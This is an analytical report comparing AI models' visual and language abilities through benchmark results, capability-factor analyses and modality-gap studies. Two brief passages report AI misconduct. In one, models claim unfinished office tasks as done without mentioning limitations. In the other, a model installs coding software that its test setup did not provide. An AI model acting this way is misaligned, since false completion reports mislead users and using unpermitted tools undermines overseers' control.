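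In the Qwen3-VL family, a larger language backbone brought only a modest improvement. The version with 4 billion parameters scored 14.6% on BabyVision, and the version with 235 billion scored 22.2%. Reasoning at length before answering raised the largest version's score by less than three points. These results suggest that vision does not improve much simply because the language model does, though the versions differ in size as well as in how well they reason.

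### How fast the scores are rising

The BabyVision figures from January are out of date. By the middle of 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 had reached 68.5%, according to LLM Stats' *BabyVision* leaderboard. The same leaderboard gives 44.6% for Qwen3.5-27B, twice the score of the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, which is almost nine times as large. Something other than size must explain the improvement. It could be better visual training in general, or practice on this kind of puzzle, as the questions have been public since January.

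The rise on HSS is less likely to come from training on the test, because Elorian's October 2026 announcement of the benchmark already included scores for all the models below. OpenAI's Sol models went from 30.0% (GPT-5.6) to 31.2% (GPT-6) and then 46.6% (GPT-6.1). Anthropic's Opus models went from 23.5% (4.8) to 30.5% (5) and then 44.6% (5.5). In both series, one step was much larger than the other, so a forecast based on any single pair of releases could have been badly wrong.

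GPT-6 Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol on several quite different vision tests. Chartography, from the data company Surge AI, tests how well models read specialised charts such as survival curves and contour maps. The other new tests come from OpenAI's announcement.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| HSS | 30.0% | 53.6% |
| Chartography | 45% | 71% |
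| ScreenSpot-Pro (finding items on a screen) | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| Transcribing string quartets (best possible score 1) | 0.19 | 0.84 |

Models have improved at vision despite the gap between their mathematical and visual performance, but the table cannot show whether getting better at mathematics caused the visual gains.

The table partly supports the idea that visual tasks improve quickly when a program can check the answers. A program can easily check whether a click landed on the right button or whether a note is correct, and scores on both tasks rose a lot. But HSS has no such simple check, and its score rose by more points than ScreenSpot-Pro's.

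Meta's Muse Spark models show that one visual score can rise while others stay flat. The computer-vision company Roboflow tests models on everyday tasks such as counting objects and reading text. Its results for versions 1.1 and 1.2 are in *Muse Spark 1.1 vs Muse Spark 1.2*, and those for version 1.3 are in *Muse Spark 1.1 vs Muse Spark 1.3*. The last row of the table below adds the HSS scores from Guo and colleagues, who did not test version 1.1.

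| Task | Muse Spark 1.1 | Muse Spark 1.2 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 76.6 | 76.6 | 74.3 |
| Object detection | 60.6 | 59.0 | 58.6 |
| Reading text | 68.8 | 68.7 | 70.4 |
| Identification | 91.7 | 89.6 | 92.7 |
| HSS | not tested | 24.5 | 37.4 |

According to Roboflow's *Muse Spark 1.2 vs Muse Spark 1.3*, version 1.2 was a coding-focused update that left performance on everyday visual tasks almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that gains in programming don't automatically carry over to vision. It would be stronger if we knew how much the update improved the model's programming.

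Version 1.3 then gained 13 points on HSS without getting better at counting or finding objects. It may have made better use of what it already perceived. Some of the gain may also come from longer reasoning, since Guo and colleagues ran version 1.3 at a higher reasoning setting and it used about 6,300 tokens per HSS question, compared with 3,600 for version 1.2.

### Do researchers choose these tests because models fail them?

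A sceptic can object that researchers have little reason to publish a visual test that models pass. If researchers look for weaknesses until they find some, the published tests will make the models' vision look worse than it is. Narayanan made a similar criticism of Moravec's paradox.

The most damaging way to select questions would be to test each one on a model and keep only those the model got wrong. Scores would then start artificially low, and later models would appear to improve just because they make different mistakes. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues describe doing this. Their reviewers removed questions that were ambiguous or relied on text or knowledge and, for HSS, questions whose answers were too plainly visible.

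A milder kind of selection certainly took place. Both teams set out to test skills that they believed existing benchmarks missed, and both excluded specialist knowledge, which is where language models are strongest. Both also required human experts or reviewers to agree on every answer, which favours people. Elorian develops visual models, so it has a commercial interest in showing that the leading models see poorly. The 40-point gap on HSS therefore applies only to the skills chosen and cannot be generalised to vision as a whole.

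One fair test is enough to refute the claim that a model which masters research mathematics must also see as well as a person, regardless of selection. Selection matters more for the claim that vision tends to follow language, for which correlations across a wide range of benchmarks are better evidence than HSS alone.

Selection can also make models look better than they are. The Aggregate Digest quotes a study of 18 widely used vision-language benchmarks, which found that many of the questions do not depend on visual cues. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier result in which a model scored 42.9% on MMMU, a set of college-level questions with images, without seeing any of the images. Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8% with the images, which probably reflects a good deal of knowledge as well as sight. Someone who looked only at its MMMU score would conclude that vision had nearly caught up, although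 its BabyVision score suggests the opposite.

Tests that models fail don't stay hard for long. BLINK, a 2024 benchmark of basic perception, was one of several that led people to describe vision-language models as more or less blind. People score 95.7% on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.7%, and by January 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 87.4%, according to Wizwand's *Visual Perception on Blink 41 (val)*. Those descriptions are now mostly out of date.

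Tests that companies design around practical work are less open to the sceptic's objection, because customers need charts read and objects counted whether or not models do it well. The best models can do some of this work but still make many mistakes. Gemini 4 Argon leads Chartography with 71.6%, and Muse Spark 1.3 scores 92.7 for identifying things but only 58.6 for marking where they are.

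## Do language and vision scores rise together?

If vision tends to follow language, models that do well on language benchmarks should usually do well on visual ones too. They broadly do, and a single number for each model can predict most of its scores fairly well. But newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything, so the scores could rise together even if progress in language did nothing for vision. The main analyses also include few visual tests.

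### One number for each model

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale of ability. They assume that each model $m$ has one capability, $C_m$, and that each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's predicted score is then

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

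The function $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 2, a model half a unit more capable should score 73%, and a model half a unit less capable should score 27%.

A program then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which is about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The models don't all need to have taken the same tests. If models A and B share one benchmark, and B and C share another, B's results let the program compare A with C. On the resulting scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

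This capability is one version of the general capability factor, the single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models' scores. The factor explains an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25.

On GeoBench, a multimodal test of identifying where a picture was taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. On SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic focuses more on code and Google more on multimodal tasks.

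### What the general factor leaves out

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for further dimensions in benchmark scores. The method starts from a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most while being uncorrelated with all the earlier ones.

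Burnham kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and he estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variance, far more than the roughly 5% expected for each component if 20 benchmarks were unrelated. Its weights were all positive, so models that did well on one benchmark tended to do well on the others.

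But this component mostly reflects language. None of the twelve benchmarks with the largest weights is mainly a test of vision. Their weights run from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4. The squares of all the weights add up to 1, and these twelve account for about 0.8 of that. The visual tests share the remaining 0.2 with all the other benchmarks, though gaps in the data may have reduced the visual tests' weights. The analysis is therefore much better evidence that science, mathematics and programming scores rise together than that vision scores rise with them.

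To see which other components mattered, Burnham compared them with components from random tables of the same shape. The second was of borderline significance and the rest looked like noise. These are the second component's largest weights:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work in a simulated company | 0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.37 |
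| OSWorld | Tasks on a computer desktop | 0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | 0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Predicting where a ball will land in a picture | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

A model that scores high on this component does better on agentic tasks, in which it acts over many steps, than its general level would suggest, and worse on video, visual physics and hard mathematics. The five models with the highest scores were all versions of Claude, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI.

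The component doesn't separate language from vision. FrontierMath consists of text, yet it falls on the same side as the two visual tests, while OSWorld, where models usually work from screenshots, falls on the other. Anthropic's priorities explain the pattern better.

Such gaps can also close. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that in mathematics, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within one point of their general index, on a scale where GPT-5 has 150. Earlier versions had larger gaps. Claude models were still better at software than their general index would suggest.

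### Deep and contingent explanations

Burnham suggests two possible reasons for the general factor. In what he calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs how well models do at tasks that look unrelated. Developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In the "contingent" world, models have many independent abilities, and each takes separate work to improve. Developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

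Suppose a company's new model gains ten points in mathematics and ten in reading charts. One ability may have raised both scores, or two teams may have each raised one. Benchmark data alone can't distinguish these cases, because the scores are the same in both. The difference matters if the company later cuts its work on charts, because chart reading would keep improving along with mathematics in the first case but stall in the second.

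AI advances vary in how many tasks they improve. AlphaGo played Go better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict fairly unselected text from the web, yet they overtook specialised programs on a wide range of language tasks.

Burnham takes the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic concentrated on agentic programming, and its models were not exceptional at advanced mathematics. He sees stronger evidence in developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries. They would have less reason to spend this way if every gain spread by itself. But he points out that they could be buying such data even if training on it also generalises very well.

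Whether scores rise together may also depend on which abilities are compared. Mathematics and programming could share a deep ability while mathematics and depth perception do not. Burnham's analysis can't rule this out, because visual tests contribute so little to it.

Experiments that change only one ability would be more informative. Meta's coding-focused update to Muse Spark was roughly such an experiment. It left performance on everyday visual tasks almost unchanged, which favours the contingent explanation. Burnham also proposes building a benchmark of something unusual that models have not trained on and seeing whether scores on it correlate with the general factor. This is difficult because outsiders don't know what the training data contained.

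Burnham expects broad improvement to continue in either world for as long as developers can pay for it. But in the contingent world, "every percentage point of improvement on every benchmark must be paid for", so a fall in investment would slow progress in vision even just after a breakthrough in language.

### How release dates inflate the correlations

Epoch AI has also used rank correlations to measure how closely pairs of benchmarks agree on the order of models, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median correlation was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so none of these figures is a correlation between language and vision.

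Some pairs of benchmarks may have had only five models in common. With five models, two unrelated tests would reach a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

A bigger problem is that the models come from different years, which Epoch AI lists among the limitations. METR's time-horizon scores, for example, cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher, whatever it measured.

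A made-up example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose researchers test models from four successive years on two skills, and the average score on each skill rises from 0 to 10, 20 and then 30. Within each year, the scores on each skill have a variance of 25, so they typically differ from that year's average by about five points. The two skills are also unrelated within each year, so a model that scores above its year's average on one skill is no more likely than the others to score above average on the second.

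The overall mean is 15, so the variance of the yearly averages is

$$\frac{(-15)^2 + (-5)^2 + 5^2 + 15^2}{4} = 125.$$

If the researchers pool all the models, each skill has a total variance of 125 + 25 = 150. The covariance between the skills is 125, and all of it comes from the yearly averages. The correlation is therefore

$$\frac{125}{150} \approx 0.83.$$

This correlation is higher than Epoch AI's median, even though the skills are unrelated within each year. With 20 such skills, a principal component analysis would find a "general factor" that explained 84% of the variance. With models from only the first two years, the correlation would fall to 25/50 = 0.5.

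Both averages rise every year in this example. The shared cause could be a common ability, or it could be that companies have more money and chips each year and spend them on everything. We can't tell which from a pooled correlation, but the correlation still gives a forecaster some reason to expect both skills to keep rising while the same conditions last.

### Comparing models of the same age

Comparing models that were available at the same time can reduce this problem. OpenAI did so when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The table below gives results on FrontierMath Tier 4; ScreenSpot-Pro, which tests finding items on a screen; and OSWorld 2.0, which consists of long tasks on a computer desktop. The OSWorld 2.0 scores include partial credit for unfinished tasks and cover only tasks that work without internet access.

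| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (%) | ScreenSpot-Pro (%) | OSWorld 2.0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 92.7 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 76.9 | 65.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 87.3 | not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | not given | 70.2 |

GPT-6 Astra leads on all three tests, and Claude Fable 5 beats GPT-5.6 Sol on both tests for which OpenAI lists scores for the two models. One would expect this if a general ability mattered. However, GPT-5.6 Sol beats Claude Opus 5 by about 10 points in mathematics but trails it by 4.5 points on OSWorld 2.0 and nearly ties with it on HSS, which tests judgment of everyday scenes. A lead in hard mathematics therefore doesn't guarantee a lead in work that involves images. This evidence is weak because four models are too few to estimate a correlation, the companies may not have tested them in exactly the same way, and OSWorld 2.0 tests much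 besides vision.

A comparison of two slightly older models also suggests that models with similar overall scores can differ noticeably on visual work. In XLANG Lab's *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both earned about 49% partial credit overall. On the 45 tasks that need visual and spatial precision, GPT-5.5 scored 51.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 43.9%. Opus 4.7 led by 52.0% to 43.1% on tasks where the agent had to recognise that it should ask the user a question, but there were only six of these.

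### A model with four abilities

In 2026 another group of researchers extended Epoch AI's index from one ability to four so that they could measure people and models on the same index. Most people are nearly perfect at VPCT and at ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles about patterns of coloured squares, but do little better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the opposite pattern. A single ability score cannot represent this difference, because whoever has the higher score should do better on both kinds of test.

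The extended version gives every test-taker four abilities, and every benchmark has a weight for each of them. A strong ability can make up for a weak one. The researchers did not decide beforehand which benchmarks belonged together. They fitted the weights to the scores and then named each axis after the benchmarks that depended on it most:

| Axis | Benchmarks that define it |
|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2, VPCT |
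| Scientific knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath, tests of chemistry and biology |
| Agentic capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro, Remote Labor Index and other long tasks |
| Legacy question answering | Older text benchmarks that models have mostly mastered |

This is some evidence that a visual test like VPCT measures something that science and mathematics benchmarks do not. At the end of August 2026, the researchers estimated that the best models had surpassed every group of people on the scientific axis, including committees of experts. On fluid intelligence, the models were probably above the average person but below experts.

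The fluid-intelligence axis does not measure vision, though. Testers usually give models the ARC-AGI grids as text, so VPCT is the only one of the axis's three main benchmarks that depends on seeing a picture. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments, but it still gets nearly half the questions on HSS wrong.

The four-axis model also rests on very little data. Only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have a score, and the average test-taker has about six scores. At first, repeated runs of the fitting program found different axes. The researchers got a stable answer only after assuming that experts are at least as good as less expert people at everything, and that each new release in a family of models probably improves on the last.

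The axes then matched across all ten runs, but four runs placed the groups of people differently. In those four, the best models were still below the average person on fluid intelligence. The statistical model is also poor evidence on whether abilities rise together, because its assumption about releases nudges them upwards over time.

Assuming four abilities rather than one predicted left-out scores much better, but much of that improvement may come from including people, whose strengths are very different from those of models. The grouping of benchmarks also depends on the method. A rougher analysis of Epoch AI's data, which grouped benchmarks by whether the same models did well on them, put VPCT with FrontierMath. That group also contained many other recent benchmarks that older models fail, so release dates may explain the grouping.

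### Computer use since METR's comparison

Two abilities can rise together while one stays years behind the other, so even a genuine correlation doesn't measure the gap between them. METR's time horizons are better for this, and in 2025 they showed computer use about two years behind software and reasoning.

These estimates are rough. METR had only an overall percentage for several benchmarks, including OSWorld, so it had to assume that success fell with task length as it did in its software tests. OSWorld was also the only benchmark of its kind with a short horizon, so METR could not tell whether such abilities generally catch up or stagnate.

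The self-driving horizon took 20 months to double. A horizon that doubles every four months grows 32-fold in that time, so the ratio between the two would grow 16-fold. Computer-use horizons kept pace but were shorter, and the equally short horizons on the text-based WebArena suggest that poor vision was not the only reason.

On short tasks, computer use has since caught up with people. The original *OSWorld* paper of 2024 reported that people completed 72.36% of its tasks and the best model 12.24%. A typical task takes a person about two minutes. These later results, from a revised version of the benchmark, are for models without extra coding tools, as listed in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026):

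| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

Not all of this rise comes from better vision. Epoch AI found that a model could do about 15% of OSWorld's tasks by typing commands in a terminal, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes installed software to edit spreadsheets with code, even when the test setup gave it no coding tools. A model that programs better can therefore score higher without any improvement in vision. About a tenth of the tasks also had serious errors.

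A newer test removes this shortcut. *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) tested whether models could edit documents, spreadsheets and presentations in a web browser using only screenshots, clicks and keystrokes, with no direct access to the files or their text. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 all scored 98% on the 52 tasks. Artificial Analysis tried to make the tasks harder but found no fair ones that separated the best models on browser use.

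The remaining errors were mostly visual. In the seven models that Artificial Analysis audited, misreading the screen accounted for 48% to 100% of the points each model lost. Several models lost no points through clicking, typing or saving, whereas mouse clicks caused most of the OSWorld failures that its makers examined in 2024. Two tasks that involve following a drawn line, a skill BabyVision also tests, accounted for every point Opus 5.5 lost and more than 90% of those GPT-6 Astra lost.

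Models also rarely reported such mistakes. Across all models, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them the model reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation. A model can therefore read a screen well enough for office work and still have specific weaknesses in perception, which it may not mention to users.

Models still have trouble with clicking in some settings. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) divides more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals and finds that click errors are an important cause of failure. Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7% on OSWorld-Pro, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

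AI agents still do worse on long computer-use tasks than on long software tasks. The typical task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original OSWorld. In June 2026 the best agent, using Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of the tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes, and none that take more than 163 minutes.

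Scores have risen quickly since then. The highest full-completion rate Steel.dev has collected is 41.7%, for Claude Fable 5.1, but Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Among results without such changes, the highest is 32.0%, for Muse Spark 1.3. With partial credit, the same two models score 77.9% and 66.9%, because an agent can satisfy most of a task's checkpoints and still miss one.

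These figures allow a rough update of METR's two-year lag. In August 2025, METR added GPT-5 to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on software tasks. By late November 2026, no published score showed an agent fully completing half of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, even though the typical task is shorter than GPT-5's software horizon. On long tasks, computer use was therefore at least 15 months behind software. The comparison is a little unfair to computer use, since XLANG Lab chose tasks with complications such as conflicting records and messages that arrive halfway through.

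In 2025 the time horizon for software tasks was between 40 and 100 times the horizon for computer use, and it is unclear whether that gap has narrowed. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not reliably measure software horizons above 16 hours. If the best models have passed 16 hours and the horizon for computer use is still below 1.6 hours, the ratio is more than 10. It could still be as high as it was in 2025, because nobody knows how far above 16 hours the software horizon now is.

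Most of the remaining lag probably has little to do with vision. *OSWORLD 2.0* attributes the failures mainly to agents forgetting stated constraints, missing information that arrives during the task, guessing when they should ask, and finishing without checking their work. An agent could make all of these mistakes even if it read every screen correctly.

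## Do models reason as well about an image as about the same content in text?

Most models do worse on a problem when they receive it as an image than as text. Strong recent models lose between about 1 and 12 percentage points when the image shows only the problem's words, and GPT-5 lost 17 when the image showed a diagram. Misreading explains part of the loss. Models also sometimes fail to apply reasoning that they clearly have, and a little extra training corrects much of this failure.

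Giving one model the same problem as text and as an image tests transfer within that model more directly than correlating scores across benchmarks does, because a mathematics test and a chart-reading test differ in many ways besides modality. When only the modality changes, any difference in score must come from the modality. A model whose reasoning carried over fully would do equally well on both versions, as long as it could read the image.

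### One problem in two forms

*Reading, Not Thinking* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. A hiker on a 12-mile trail walks the first 4 miles in an hour and the next 2 miles in another hour. How fast must she walk the rest to average 4 miles per hour? Given the problem as text, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small version of Alibaba's model, worked out that the whole hike must take three hours, which leaves one hour for the last six miles, and correctly answered 6. Given a picture of the same sentences, it answered 12 and showed no working.

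Researchers call the resulting difference in accuracy the modality gap. The simplest way to measure it is to print the text of a problem as an image. This guarantees that the content is the same, but the image shows only text, not a scene. Other researchers replace single words with pictures, or choose subjects like chess, where a position can be drawn as a board or written as a line of letters and digits. Interpreting these images is closer to ordinary seeing, but it is harder to be sure that they match the text.

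### Separating reading from reasoning

Lau, Nguyen and Low (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Enough*, printed the 500 mathematics problems of MATH-500 in black on white. They also added a third condition, in which the model first copies the text out of the image and then solves the problem from its own copy. If $A$ is accuracy, the gap splits into two parts:

$$A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{image}} = (A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{transcribed}}) + (A_{\text{transcribed}} - A_{\text{image}}).$$

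The first bracket is the loss from misreading. The second is the loss that remains when the model can read the words but has to reason from the image directly. For Qwen3-VL-8B the figures are

$$75.53 - 70.87 = (75.53 - 76.40) + (76.40 - 70.87) = -0.87 + 5.53 = 4.66.$$

The model did slightly better with its own copy than with the original text, probably by chance. Reading errors therefore explain none of the 4.7-point gap. The other three models that Lau and colleagues tested this way show the same pattern (accuracies in per cent, differences from unrounded scores):

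| Model | Text | Transcribed | Image | Lost in reading | Lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-1B | 45.1 | 44.7 | 37.3 | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.9 | 52.9 | 39.9 | −2.1 | 13.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 63.8 | 64.8 | 58.3 | −1.0 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 75.5 | 76.4 | 70.9 | −0.9 | 5.5 |

In one problem, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by. Qwen2.5-VL-7B read the fraction correctly from the image and calculated that 10 × 3/2 = 15, but said Remmy should multiply by 15. Given the problem as text, it also calculated 15 but correctly answered 3/2.

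Lau and colleagues also point out that 92% of Qwen3-VL-8B's wrong answers were on problems it had transcribed correctly. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model transcribed 97% of all the problems correctly, so most of its mistakes would be on correctly transcribed problems whatever caused them. It also got about a quarter of the problems wrong even when given them as text.

The comparison with transcribed text is better evidence, but a model might read text in an image less accurately while solving a problem than when its only task is to copy the text. The experiment shows that the language backbone can recover the words from the image vectors, but not that it recovers them equally well when it hasn't been asked to transcribe them.

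Larger and newer models also do worse with images than with text. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 82.0% with text and 77.8% with images. Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B lost 8.3 points and Google's Gemma 4 31B lost 10.1. On MATH-500, which is easy for all three models, they lost only two or three points.

Lau and colleagues compared only text and images for these models, so some of the loss may come from misread formulas. They also limited answers to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut some solutions short. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so Gemini's 4.2-point difference is about eight questions.

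### Why the measured gaps differ so much

*VISTA-Bench* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gave models 1,500 questions both as text and as images of that text. A third of the questions involve no other picture. The rest come with a photograph or diagram, which the model sees in both conditions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.6 points lower when the questions were images, and the largest drop among the more than 30 models tested was 31.0 points.

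*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) replaces individual words with pictures in questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. For example, a picture of playing cards might replace the word "cards". The 1,516 questions contain 6,946 pictures. All 42 models scored lower with the pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 points and by 19.6 on average.

*SEAM* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) has 3,200 questions on chess, chemistry, music and networks of connected points, all of which have a standard diagram and a standard written notation. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 82.7% when given the notation and 57.8% when given the diagrams.

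Some models took more than one of these tests, which makes the effect of the test itself easier to see:

| Model | Test | What changes | Text (%) | Image (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | VISTA-Bench | Words become print in an image | 81.9 | 80.3 | 1.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | TokenSwap | Pictures replace some words | 97.6 | 91.4 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | MMLU, from Sun and colleagues | Words become print in an image | 92.3 | 90.9 | 1.4 |
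| GPT-5.2 | VISTA-Bench | Words become print in an image | 69.5 | 57.8 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | TokenSwap | Pictures replace some words | 97.2 | 88.7 | 8.5 |
| GPT-5 | TokenSwap | Pictures replace some words | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5 | SEAM | A diagram replaces notation | 80.4 | 63.2 | 17.2 |

Pictures are usually harder than print because the model has to recognise what they show. Hua and colleagues tested this by replacing each picture with an image of the corresponding printed word. GPT-5.1 scored 98.0% with plain text, 97.6% with printed words and 90.3% with pictures, so nearly all of its drop in accuracy came from the pictures. In seven of the nine models tested, the change from printed words to pictures accounted for 72% to 95% of the drop. The other two, both weak models, lost nearly as much accuracy with printed words as with pictures. Adding blank white images to the original text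 changed accuracy by no more than one percentage point, so the longer input did not cause the drop.

Some of the loss in TokenSwap may occur because the pictures are unclear, though. Two people picking the intended word from four options were right for 92% and 89% of the pictures, and a question contains between four and five pictures on average. Hua and colleagues kept only questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could still answer after captions replaced the pictures. This limits the problem but probably doesn't remove it, so the smallest gaps, of about 4 to 6 points, may partly reflect unclear pictures.

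Diagrams require further perceptual skills. A line of chess notation lists the pieces and empty squares row by row, while a drawing requires the model to locate every piece. Models do poorly at following lines and judging positions on BabyVision, the test of basic visual skills, so SEAM's large gaps are not surprising. But SEAM's scores alone don't show whether a model misread the position of a piece or reasoned badly about it.

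GPT-5 gave the same answer to the image and text versions of a SEAM question 62.7% of the time. If the two sets of answers had been unrelated, they would still have agreed about 53% of the time, because both were often correct. So the model seems to solve the two versions in rather different ways.

The two results for GPT-5.2 on printed text are harder to reconcile. VISTA-Bench includes 500 knowledge questions that have no picture apart from the printed question itself, and GPT-5.2's score on them fell from 83.2% as text to 70.2% as images. Sun and colleagues found that its score fell by only 1.4 points on similar questions. GPT-5.2's text scores also differ by nine points between the two studies, so one team must have used harder questions or different settings, and the teams also laid out the images differently. A single figure for a model's modality gap is therefore not very informative.

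Hua and colleagues compared eight models that had taken both TokenSwap and SEAM. Models with high accuracy on one test usually had high accuracy on the other, but the sizes of their gaps on the two tests were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). The tests seem to measure different weaknesses, though eight models are too few to be sure.

### Do the models misread, or fail to use what they read?

Liu and colleagues conclude that weak perception is the main cause of the gap, while Lau and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite. Both rely on a similar result, that converting the image back into text recovers much of the lost accuracy.

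They disagree partly because Liu and colleagues used a separate text-recognition program, PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 59.1% with the original text, 56.0% with the program's transcript and 52.3% with the image. The transcript recovered 3.7 of the 6.8 points lost by using the image. But the program may read better than Qwen3-VL-8B, so the gain could come from better reading or from receiving text instead of an image. A transcript written by the tested model itself is a better test because it adds no reading ability that the model lacks.

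*Reading, Not Thinking* includes that test for the same model, and the answer depends on the task:

| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text | Own transcript | Image | Lost in reading | Lost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 94.8 | 30.7 | −1.2 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | 78.4 | 73.6 | 71.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |

On GSM8K, the model could read the problems but failed to solve them from the image. On MMLU, most of the loss also appeared when the model worked from its own transcript, which suggests misreading or lost formatting. Lau and colleagues' conclusion therefore holds for printed mathematics problems but not for all printed text.

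Transcribing can also lower accuracy. GPT-5.2 scored 96.5% on GSM8K directly from images but only 68.2% from its own transcripts of them. When that happens, the formula counts a loss as misreading even though the model had no trouble with the image.

### Why a model might reason less well from an image

Some models reason less when they see an image. On GSM8K, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote an average of 617 characters per answer when the problem was given as text and 32 when it was given as an image. When Sun and colleagues added "Please think step-by-step" to the image, the model's score rose from 30.7% to 87.0% without any training. Most of the gap between its text and image scores therefore came from answering too briefly. The model may have learned to do this from image training data, which often consists of short questions with short answers.

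Shorter answers to images also help explain why Qwen3-VL-8B had a gap of 63 points between text and images on GSM8K but less than 5 in the MATH-500 experiment. Lau and colleagues asked for step-by-step reasoning in both conditions, and the model's answers were about equally long. It still did worse with images, so brevity cannot be the whole explanation. InternVL3-8B lost 35 points on GSM8K with images, even though it wrote slightly more in response to them than to text.

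Sun and colleagues also classified 5,245 errors and found that calculation errors made up 16.7% of those on images and 11.1% of those on text. They take the higher share on images as a sign that models skip their working. But the difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared errors on the same benchmarks, so it adds little to the evidence from answer lengths.

Lau and colleagues suggest a deeper cause, which is that the image vectors may carry the right content without activating the reasoning that the backbone learned from text. To look for this, they recorded the model's internal state on text problems, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and found the directions in which the two states differed most. They then measured how much of the model's state lay along those directions when it processed an image. The model was more likely to answer correctly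 on images for which this share was higher, with correlations of about 0.4.

They also trained a copy of Qwen3-VL-8B to reason better from images, then inserted the copy's internal representations of each image into the original model. The original model's accuracy rose from 70.9% to 75.2%, almost its score on text. This supports their explanation, because accuracy improved without any change to the backbone. However, the inserted representations may also have contained partial results that the trained copy had already worked out.

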